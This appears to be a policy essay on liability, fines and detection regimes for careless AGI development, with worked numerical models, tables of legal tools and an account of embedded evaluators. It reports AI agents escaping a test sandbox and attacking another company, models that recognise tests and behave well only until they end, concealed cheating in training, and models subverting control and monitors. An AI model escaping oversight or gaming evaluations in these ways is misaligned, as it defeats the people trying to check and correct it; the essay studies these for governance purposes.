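No company could compensate the world for a catastrophe caused by AGI, and a company would probably escape a lawsuit if the catastrophe destroyed the courts. Both are reasons to prefer rules to liability. Liability has the advantage that a laboratory knows more about its own system than any official does, but this knowledge is useful only if the laboratory looks for danger and believes what it finds.

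A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), formalizes these considerations. Each party chooses how much to spend on care, and spending more makes an accident less likely. Under liability alone, the party counts the harm only up to the value of its own assets, and multiplies that amount by the chance of being sued. It therefore takes too little care if the harm exceeds its assets or if it might escape a suit. If it also underestimates the harm, it takes even less care.

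Rules have a different weakness because the regulator in the model cannot tell which parties are most dangerous and so sets one standard for all. Parties with less than average potential for harm then take too much care, and the most dangerous take too little.

Shavell finds that it is often best to combine a fairly modest standard for everyone with liability that pushes the most dangerous parties beyond it. But if the parties' assets are very small compared with the harm they could cause, or lawsuits are very unlikely, liability no longer pushes anyone beyond the standard. This seems to be true of an AGI that could kill everyone. For smaller accidents, such as the break-ins of 2026, the combination still makes sense because the companies could pay.

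*Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* argues instead that liability handles very unlikely events better than regulation does, because regulations are slow and expensive to write and enforce. That argument is persuasive when thousands of firms make products that rarely hurt anyone, but it is weaker for AGI while there are only a few leading builders to inspect. The paper also favours regulation when companies are too poor to pay for the harm they cause.

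To get around the problem of payment, Tan proposes requiring a builder to place a large sum in escrow or a catastrophe bond, outside its control, before deploying an AGI. The builder would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not the system turned out to be misaligned.

Tan calculates that removing the incentive to deploy too early in a two-player race would take a deposit of 2*L*, where *L* is each player's loss from a catastrophe. He accepts that nobody could afford this, though a smaller deposit would still help. However, his formula multiplies the deposit by the probability of misalignment, which would be correct only if the builder got its money back whenever an uncertified system proved safe. Under the rule he describes, a builder that deploys an uncertified system always forfeits the deposit, so by the same reasoning the deposit needs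 to be only 2*pL*, where *p* is the risk of misalignment. For a loss of 1,000 and a risk of 20%, that is 400 instead of 2,000. The deposit could still be unaffordable for a loss on the scale of human extinction, but punishing the careless act requires a much smaller deposit than punishing the result.

### Careful builders who still fail

A penalty for careless development gives a builder who has taken every required precaution no reason to do more. If the system is misaligned anyway, the catastrophe still happens even though the threat of punishment worked as intended.

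Suppose care cuts each builder's true risk of causing a catastrophe from 20% to 5%. With ten independent builders, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 89% to 40%, which is a large improvement but still not safe. If care cut each builder's risk to 0.1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe among the ten would be about 1%.

| True risk per builder | 3 builders | 10 builders | 50 builders |
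|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

The value of punishing carelessness depends on how safe a careful builder is and on how many builders there are. If each careful builder has a 5% chance of causing disaster, fifty builders would probably cause one even if they all complied perfectly. If each has a 0.1% chance, it would take about 510 builders to bring the total risk to 40%. Nobody knows how much risk remains under the best current safety methods, and a regulator could enforce a weak standard perfectly without finding out.

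A careful builder may also have no reason of its own to stop. The builder in the example expects a payoff of 25 when the true risk is 5% and the cost of care is included. It could know the exact risk, obey every rule and still choose to build, because it doesn't count what everyone else would lose. Preventing that requires limiting the risk itself, or who may build, as well as penalizing carelessness.

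Builders may also respond to a safety rule by taking more risk elsewhere. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three laboratories racing through the period in which AI takes over AI research. Initially, each devotes half its computing power to making its models more capable and 5% to safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A rule that raises every laboratory's safety share to 25% lowers that chance only to 53.6%, because the laboratories take computing power away from their customers, raise the share for capabilities to 75%, and reach dangerous abilities sooner. If a common rule also set their speed at the level best for the group, the risk would be 4.1%.

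More productive safety research has a similar drawback. If each month of it yielded 25% more, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% with the laboratories at their old speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. The risk also depends on the number of competitors. With the safety share back at 5%, it is 53% for two laboratories and 81% for four or five.

These percentages are illustrations of how the model works, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which judged that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. The comparison within the model is more informative than the numbers, and suggests that a definition of careless development that covers only safety work and ignores speed would miss much of the danger.

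In September 2026, leaders of six companies that make AI systems or chips signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the same paper, the companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord does not limit the speed of development or set any penalties, so *S* is zero in the model of conduct penalties. The accord therefore relies on the companies' own judgment of the value of care.

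### Penalties that cause too much caution

If the regulator overestimates the risk, a conduct penalty could force builders to waste money on unnecessary precautions. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) found that punishing unsafe developers in a model of an AI race generally reduced unsafe behaviour, but very effective punishment also suppressed fast development when the risk was low and society would have gained from the speed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) similarly finds that audits and fines lead companies selling access to AI models to invest more in safety, but reduce the profits from adopting AI and may slow its spread. That result assumes perfect enforcement.

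One response is to punish developers only for breaking safety commitments they chose to make. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), developers can commit to safe methods and signal this to others. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that sanctioning only developers who had made such a commitment greatly reduced unsafe behaviour where safety was better for society, and did not hinder useful innovation. This approach may suit ordinary AI products, but for AGI it would exempt the wrong people, because a builder convinced that its system is safe could avoid every sanction by making no commitment.

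The objection is also weaker for AGI because the builder counts only its own losses. Suppose the careless builder is right that care reduces the risk only from 1% to 0.5%. Care then costs the builder 14.5 more than it saves the builder in expected losses. But the reduction is worth more than 14.5 to everyone else if a catastrophe would cause them losses above 2,900. A catastrophe would almost certainly do so, since 2,900 is less than three times the builder's own loss.

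False accusations are a more serious problem. If inspectors wrongly find carelessness in 20% of careful builders, taking care no longer guarantees that a builder will avoid punishment, so the penalty needed at a 50% detection rate rises from 29 to just over 48. If the penalty exceeded about 372, even careful builders would expect to lose money and would give up. This would drive out the builders who follow the rules and leave the field to those beyond the regulator's reach, though people who think there are too many builders might welcome the reduction.

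### Penalties that cause concealment

Builders might hide their carelessness instead of correcting it. Suppose the careless builder can spend 5 to cut its chance of detection from 50% to 10%, perhaps by leaving some training runs out of its records.

| Penalty | Payoff if openly careless | Payoff if careless and hiding it | Payoff if careful | Builder's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 84 | 74.5 | Be openly careless |
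| 40 | 69 | 80 | 74.5 | Hide |
| 100 | 39 | 74 | 74.5 | Take care |

A penalty of 40 would have been enough if hiding were impossible. Here it only leads the builder to hide its carelessness, and the regulator needs a penalty above 95 to make care the better choice. If hiding worked perfectly, no penalty would be enough, because the hidden builder would keep its payoff of 84 however large the penalty.

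*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) derives the same effect for AI models in training, where a fine increases the advantage of concealed cheating over open cheating. The comparison with companies is only an analogy, but the logic applies regardless of who is cheating. A higher penalty gives companies more reason to be careful but also more reason to hide carelessness, and which they choose depends on how well hiding works.

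A penalty that encourages concealment could leave everyone worse off than no penalty at all. A company that hides a near miss keeps its rivals from learning from it. Anthropic's search of its own test records shows how much a company can find when it is willing to look. The danger is greatest if the penalty depends on what a test reveals, because a builder can then avoid punishment by not testing. A regulator can reduce this incentive by punishing builders who skip tests or hide results, and by not fining those who find and report a flaw.

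### Builders who expect to dominate

Even a guaranteed fine may not deter a builder who thinks the first AGI will bring lasting power over everyone else. Tan concedes that for such a builder, losing the deposit could be "a rational price to pay".

Suppose the prize is 10,000, and taking care slows the builder and cuts its chance of finishing first from 60% to 40%. Care then lowers its expected winnings by about 2,000, a hundred times what it spends on testing. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty for carelessness would have to be about 4,000 and rise in proportion to the prize. A builder that expects to be beyond the reach of any court after winning would also ignore a fine the government planned to collect later.

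Tan proposes sharing the prize. In the earlier example of his two-player race, each player goes ahead for any prize above 20 if the loser gets nothing. If the loser receives 40% of the prize, that threshold rises to 100. Deployment would benefit the two players together only at 2,020, and raising the threshold that far would require giving the loser 49.5%. The players would therefore have to split the prize almost equally, and the loser would have to trust a newly dominant winner to hand over its share.

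Stopping careless projects is more promising than fining them, because a builder who is stopped loses the prize, so the penalty grows with the prize. Suppose a regulator who detects carelessness shuts the project down before launch. With a 50% chance of detection, the careless builder's chance of winning falls from 60% to 30%, which is below the 40% it would have had by taking care. The builder does better to take care whenever the chance of detection is above about one third. This holds whether the prize is 10,000 or 10 million, because the cost of testing matters little at either size. A government can use this threat, known as deterrence by denial, against a company on its own territory, but it has no such authority over another government.

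## Defining and detecting careless AI development

Punishing careless AI development before it causes harm requires a standard for careful work and a real chance of catching developers who fall short of it. Both the standard and the means of detection are still at an early stage.

### What could count as reckless today

The clearest candidates for careless development are training a model past a capability threshold without testing it, running dangerous tests in a poorly isolated environment, and continuing despite warning signs in test results. A developer can recognise each of these at the time.

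Well-informed people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, which makes thresholds harder to enforce than they look. Anthropic has set itself an early warning threshold for the risks of AI systems automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had read a private version of the risk report and much other unpublished data, so a lack of access doesn't fully explain the disagreement. A prosecutor would struggle to show that a company consciously ignored a threshold it honestly believed it had not reached.

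A threshold based on computing power would be harder to dispute, because anyone with the records can count the operations in a training run. But it would miss a developer who used a better algorithm to build an equally capable system with less computing power.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, list questions that are a reasonable start for judging how carefully a company isolates its AI agents. They ask how hard OpenAI's sandbox was to escape, whether the company had seen similar incidents before, how long it took to detect the breach, and how quickly it warned the people affected. A company that keeps good records can answer all of these. Someone still has to decide which answers are good enough, because agents can escape even from a sandbox that the company has tested, as they did at OpenAI.

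Judgements of carelessness will probably get stricter, because each public accident makes similar ones harder to excuse. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena found it hard to imagine that OpenAI had expected its agents to escape and attack another company. A laboratory that runs the same kind of test in 2027 will find it harder to claim that it did not expect such an outcome.

Continuing after a warning is the closest of these to recklessness as the Model Penal Code defines it, because an alert is evidence that somebody knew of the danger. But, as at OpenAI, the people who saw the alert may not be the people who decided to continue. A rule could require one named person to read every unresolved alert and sign off before a run restarts, so that the person who decides to continue also knows about the warnings.

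### Why a careful builder's tests may prove little

All these requirements concern what the builder did. Whether anyone can yet test the system itself is a matter of dispute.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra also thinks that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, and that talk of auditing them is premature. Cotra wants shared technical standards enforced across the industry and internationally, but thinks outside investigators should first produce and publish much more evidence about the risk, in enough detail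 for other scientists to reach their own conclusions.

OpenAI and its assessors are already trying to verify specific claims. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, will examine four: that training did not encourage models to subvert control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are more precise than a general assurance of safety, though each still depends on judgement about what counts as a demanding test.

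Outside review can at least expose a weak argument, though a better-supported argument can still be wrong. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR published an updated review alongside it, anticipating changes to the report.

Test results are less reliable when models suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises earlier work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. Suppose 20% of the systems that reach a final test are misaligned, aligned systems always pass, and the test exposes 90% of misaligned systems that behave naturally. A system that passes then has only a 2.4% chance of being misaligned. But if three quarters of the misaligned systems recognise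 the test and behave well until it is over, the chance is 16%, not much below the original 20%. The builder may have run the test conscientiously in both cases. AISI reported in December 2026 that newer models are also becoming harder to monitor.

Cotra's objection is strong against certifying a system as safe but weaker against punishing an obvious lapse, because nobody needs a mature science of alignment to know that an unmonitored hacking test should not have internet access. For now, penalties would work better if they targeted missing tests, poor isolation and unexplained alerts rather than disappointing test scores.

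### Computing sites, incident reports and whistleblowers

Large computing sites are the easiest part of AI development to see from outside. They need land, electricity and many chips, so satellite images and sales records can help identify who is able to train a large model. But these sources reveal almost nothing about how carefully a developer works, because a data centre running a hacking test with monitoring off looks much like one running it with monitoring on.

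Incident reports could reveal more, but American law requires few of them. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define identically. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena point out that the July break-in at Hugging Face fits none of these.

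The fourth category covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena went through these conditions one by one:

- The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers, which might be deception. They might also have been using every available means to solve the task, without trying to hide anything.
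- OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, and apparently did not foresee an attack on a real company. This condition is arguably met.
- The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest to show, because the break-in hurt nobody and cost little money.

These laws require a report only when all the conditions hold at once, so OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the incident. A developer may also be unable to tell whether the conditions hold until somebody has investigated, and the report is supposed to make that investigation possible. Even a mandatory report needs to include little more than the date and a short summary.

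These laws would probably not have forced a less cooperative company to publish what OpenAI disclosed in its August technical report. Arnold and Llerena want companies to be required to report whatever is most likely to change people's understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour or a failed safeguard, even in models they use only internally. They also criticise state laws that restrict agencies from sharing what they learn about internal use, because the federal government is better placed to act on it.

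Whistleblowers can see things that satellites and summary reports don't show. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. An engineer who knows that the director skipped a required test is a serious threat to that director. Whistleblowing is much less useful if everyone at the company sincerely believes the system is safe, or if the warning signs are spread among teams that don't talk to each other. A clear testing requirement helps here because an employee can report a missing test without arguing that the system is dangerous.

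### Evaluators inside the companies

The newest channel is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) named four organisations that would work inside the company on narrower projects.

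| Evaluator | Arrangement | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six employees, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Risks from Anthropic's models | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions |
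| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about models that are only in internal use |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by reward, and the monitors meant to catch it | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who analyse models' inner workings | Problems that arise during training | OpenAI can redact confidential information; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

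The terms at Anthropic come partly from *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). The terms for Apollo, Goodfire and METR at OpenAI come partly from the announcements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment, will disclose which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the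 OpenAI Foundation's board.

Redaction has already mattered a good deal. METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions. For METR's November report on how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

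Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, because much of the danger comes from later builders catching up, but it would not justify withholding the evidence from a regulator bound to secrecy. So far, even legislators have not received it. In a letter of 4 December to a House of Commons committee, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to supply the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

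OpenAI's programme has run into a dispute over access. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo thinks OpenAI has narrowed the pilot, potentially too far for Apollo to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI now took the full scope to be "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Before the dispute, safety researchers had told NPR that the programme fell far short of the company's promise of employee-level access (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the programme because it was voluntary.

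The main weakness of Anthropic's evaluators as a way of catching carelessness is that they come by invitation. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot turn its examiners away or decide what the regulator may read. Invited evaluators will see most at the companies that worry most about safety. A builder convinced that its system is harmless has little reason to invite them, and without an invitation its chance of being caught this way would be zero in the earlier model.

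Several weak detection channels could together catch most careless builders. If five independent channels each caught 20% of them, at least one channel would catch 67%. But real channels tend to fail together, because a company that keeps poor records leaves its evaluators and whistleblowers with less to find and has less to put in an incident report.

### Can states see what their rivals are doing?

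A state monitoring a rival's AI development may have no evaluators or incident reports to rely on, only satellites and spies. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues, for four reasons, that these are not good enough to support MAIM, the proposed system of deterrence by sabotage (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, AI Frontiers, August 2025).

States would watch chips, computing power and data centres because these are visible, but they could miss progress that comes from new algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American companies had spent on comparable systems, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts too short for a rival to notice and respond. States would have to monitor at least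 a dozen laboratories in the United States alone, some spread over several sites. Spying can also cause a crisis, because an agent sent to check on a rival's progress can steal the secrets needed to overtake that rival.

Arnold thinks that either overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, conclude that it was racing toward superintelligence, and order sabotage. Or they might miss a new model design and do nothing until China had won the race. A state that wants to avoid sabotage also has a strong incentive to release false information that makes it look further behind than it is.

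Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, want states to develop ways of telling dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones. They suggest that AI-assisted verification could help in the far future, when development may be less centralised or need less computing power. Arnold replies that such tools do not exist and may arrive too late. However, some of his own observations suggest that detection may be easier than this implies. Security at Western laboratories is lax, which makes them easier to spy on, and leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models.

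Whether a threat deters a builder depends on how likely the builder thinks detection is, so a spy service can support deterrence without seeing everything, as long as its rival doubts that a secret project would stay secret. Incomplete surveillance works better for deterring a reckless project than for deciding whether to attack one, because that decision requires being right about a particular case.

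METR's experience at Anthropic supports Arnold on that harder task. After eleven weeks inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. A foreign intelligence service would usually have worse access and less cooperation. Even an accurate measure of a rival's progress would not show how carefully the rival was working. A spy would need a laboratory's internal messages to find out whether it had ignored an alert, and a government that admitted having those messages would lose the source.

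### When penalties discourage reporting

Most of these channels depend partly on what companies choose to write down and disclose. Penalties can encourage companies to conceal information, which would weaken several of these channels. Arnold and Llerena note that while reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. They also warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a company has an incentive to do a poor one or none at all.

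Suppose a company discovers that its agents escaped from a sandbox and that nobody outside has noticed. If it reports the escape, it faces a penalty of 100. If it hides the escape, it has a 10% chance of being caught and facing the same penalty, so its expected penalty is only 10. To make the company better off reporting, the government would have to raise the penalty for hiding an escape above 1,000 or cut the penalty for reporting one below 10. Cutting the penalty for reporting is easier, and it does not rely on the company's estimate of its chance of being caught.

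Aviation has used that approach since the 1970s. Pilots and other workers in the United States can send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System but has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration can still record a violation it discovers some other way, but it generally waives the fine or suspension for anyone who reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and repeat offenders can lose it.

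This is a good model for AI because it excludes deliberate acts. A laboratory could report an unexpected escape without penalty, but a director who knowingly skipped the isolation checks would still be penalized. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest letting companies make anonymous and combined reports. Companies would send a short notice first and the details later, so that staff can concentrate on stopping the harm.

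Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation. America has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a description of the system involved might be enough to identify its builder. Protection for those who report would therefore have to come mainly from the promise not to punish them. It would also help to send the reports to a body that cannot impose fines, just as pilots send theirs to NASA. In Britain, AISI could receive them, since it already studies dangerous behaviour in companies' models and is not their regulator.

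## Fines, damages and criminal penalties for AI developers

In the United States, the main legal threat to a careless AI developer is having to compensate the people its system harms. Fines for breaking safety rules can apply before anyone is hurt, but American fines are small. The European Union can impose much larger ones, and a bill in the US Congress would introduce prison for individuals and closure for companies.

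This is how the main tools stood in early December 2026:

| Legal tool | Status | What triggers it | Who pays, and how much | Can it apply before a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for negligence | In force | Harm that reasonable care would have prevented | The developer; the cost of the harm | Only after some harm |
| Strict liability for catastrophes | Model bill | Mass casualties, huge property damage or disrupted infrastructure | The developers involved; the cost of the harm plus civil penalties | No |
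| Punitive damages for near misses | Academic proposal | A smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe | The developer; a share of the catastrophe's expected cost | Yes, after the smaller accident |
| Shared residual liability | Academic proposal | A catastrophe whose cost exceeds what the developer can pay | The other leading developers; the shortfall | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | Breaking the Act's duties, intentionally or negligently | The developer; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
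| California's SB 53 | In force | Missing or false safety documents, unreported incidents, broken safety commitments | A large developer; up to $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Missing reports or false statements | A large developer; up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Yes |
| Failure to prevent harm | Proposed crime | Serious harm by an AI system, unless the company proves it took reasonable precautions | The company; no amount proposed | Only after some harm |
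| Reckless endangerment | In force in many states, but untested on AGI | Consciously putting people in danger of death or serious injury | The person responsible; up to a year in prison under the Model Penal Code | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in Congress | Building superintelligence or systems that could lead to it | Individuals, up to 20 years in prison; companies, forced closure | Yes |

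### Negligence and strict liability

People who carelessly injure others or damage their property usually have to pay for the harm. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), this rule covers AI developers without any new statute. One of their hypothetical cases resembles the break-in at Hugging Face two years later. Researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a weakness in the test environment and damages property around the world. The company could be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions.

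Negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have done, so an honest but careless belief that the system was safe is no defence. This standard is stricter than the Model Penal Code's default, which requires the defendant to have been aware of the risk. But the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter developers who do not expect an accident.

The injured person also has to show that the carelessness caused the injury. A company that skipped a test could argue that the test would not have found the flaw, and it might be right, since current tests often prove little. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects courts to relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear, as they have before. In one American case, a sailor fell from a ship, and nobody noticed until more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain decided not to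 attempt a rescue. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved the sailor, but the court awarded full damages.

Under strict liability, people who keep wild animals or store explosives in a populated area have to pay for the harm these cause, however careful they were. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI belongs in the same category. Some dangerous AI behaviour emerges in ways that nobody can yet predict or prevent, and Weil thinks a negligence claim over such behaviour would fail because no court could name the precaution that the developer should have taken.

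Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find it negligent to release such a system at all. He cites a judge's remark in a 1951 English case that cricket should not be played on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. He also doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer who argued that nobody could have foreseen its model's behaviour.

He is probably right about the jury, but a threat has to influence the builder before the release. Under strict liability, even a careful builder has to account for the risk that remains after every precaution, and that risk may be a reason to cancel the project. Under a negligence standard, the builder has to guess whether a court would consider the release itself careless.

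Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability would discourage useful work. A developer does not collect all the benefits of its models, so making it pay for all the harm could stop it from releasing a model that does more good than damage. For example, a model that helps attackers break into computers may help defenders even more. This objection is a good reason to be cautious about strict liability for ordinary models, but it matters less for a system with a serious chance of killing everyone.

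### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

A company cannot lose more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of harm pays for at most a tenth of it. Suppose a precaution costs $20 billion and lowers the chance of such a disaster by one percentage point. It prevents $100 billion of expected harm but saves the company only $10 billion, so the company does not take it.

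Excessive optimism makes this worse. If the company believes the precaution would lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected saving falls to $1 billion, a hundredth of the precaution's actual value.

Harm on this scale is plausible. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI system might help someone release a worse virus.

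Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability. Under strict liability, a company gains nothing from making a disaster smaller if it would go bankrupt anyway. Under negligence, extra care might persuade a jury to clear the company, which would then survive. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in harm and can choose between three safety programmes. The table below shows the expected costs in millions of dollars, assuming that a developer always pays damages if it falls short of the court's standard of care and never pays them if it meets the standard.

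| Safety programme | Price | Remaining risk | Cost to society, including the harm | Developer's cost under strict liability | Under negligence, if the advanced programme is enough | Under negligence, if only the comprehensive one is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
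| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but strict liability leads the developer to buy only the basic one. A negligence rule does better if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the developer then prefers it. If courts require the comprehensive programme, the developer buys the basic one and accepts the risk of bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can produce more care in this situation. He also thinks it gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on these figures the incentive is far too weak.

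A company that already expects ruin may become more reckless. Ramakrishnan points out that the final judgment can come long after a disaster. In the meantime, racing to build a more powerful system might be the company's only chance of earning enough to survive, and the company has little left to lose if that system also causes a disaster.

### Proposals to make the industry pay more

Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by making companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review, he proposes adding punitive damages when an AI system causes an accident that could have been far worse.

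Suppose a company worth $1 trillion uses a careless design that has a 10% chance of causing a minor break-in that costs $100 million, and a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 billion, but the company counts only $1 billion of that because bankruptcy limits its loss to $1 trillion. A court could make the company account for the other $9 billion by adding $90 billion to the damages if the minor break-in occurs.

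Punitive damages based on the court's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would deter an optimistic builder better than ordinary damages. The builder may think a catastrophe is impossible, but for the threat to work it only has to believe that minor accidents happen, which is hard to deny after 2026.

The obstacles are serious, however. No settled method exists for estimating the chance of catastrophe, and if the court put it at 1% instead of 0.1%, the punitive damages would be $900 billion. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, and in this example they are 900 times as large. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference. Weil would drop that condition, but until a court or legislature drops it, a developer who never noticed the danger is unlikely to face punitive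 damages.

Damages also depend on the victim suing. As Slabe notes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. That made commercial sense for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Others have since sued OpenAI, but a system of punitive damages would work poorly if those with the clearest claims preferred to settle quietly.

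A model bill published in July 2026 would apply strict liability only to the largest disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a text that any American state could adopt, written by a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology. It covers disasters that:

- kill at least 100 people
- seriously injure or sicken at least 500
- cause more than $1 billion of property damage within a year
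- significantly disrupt critical infrastructure

Under the bill, victims could sue any leading developer that contributed to the model, including the maker of an earlier version that someone else built on. Each developer would owe the full amount and could seek a share from the others. A company that published a model's weights would be responsible for foreseeable disasters for five years. Businesses that only use the model would not be liable, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to them. A state's attorney general could also seek up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if critical infrastructure was involved.

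The bill would prevent developers from arguing in their defense that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. It would also bar AI systems from owning property or making contracts, which would rule out Salib and Goldstein's idea of giving them something to lose.

The bill is clearly better for victims than having to prove carelessness. As a deterrent to accidents, it has the same weaknesses as any threat that takes effect only after a catastrophe. It does not require developers to carry insurance, and the 2026 break-ins would fall far below its thresholds.

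Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If a developer caused a catastrophe that it could not pay for, the other leading developers would cover the rest, much as American insurers do when one of them fails. With five companies worth $1 trillion each, the victims of a $10 trillion disaster could recover up to half of their losses instead of a tenth.

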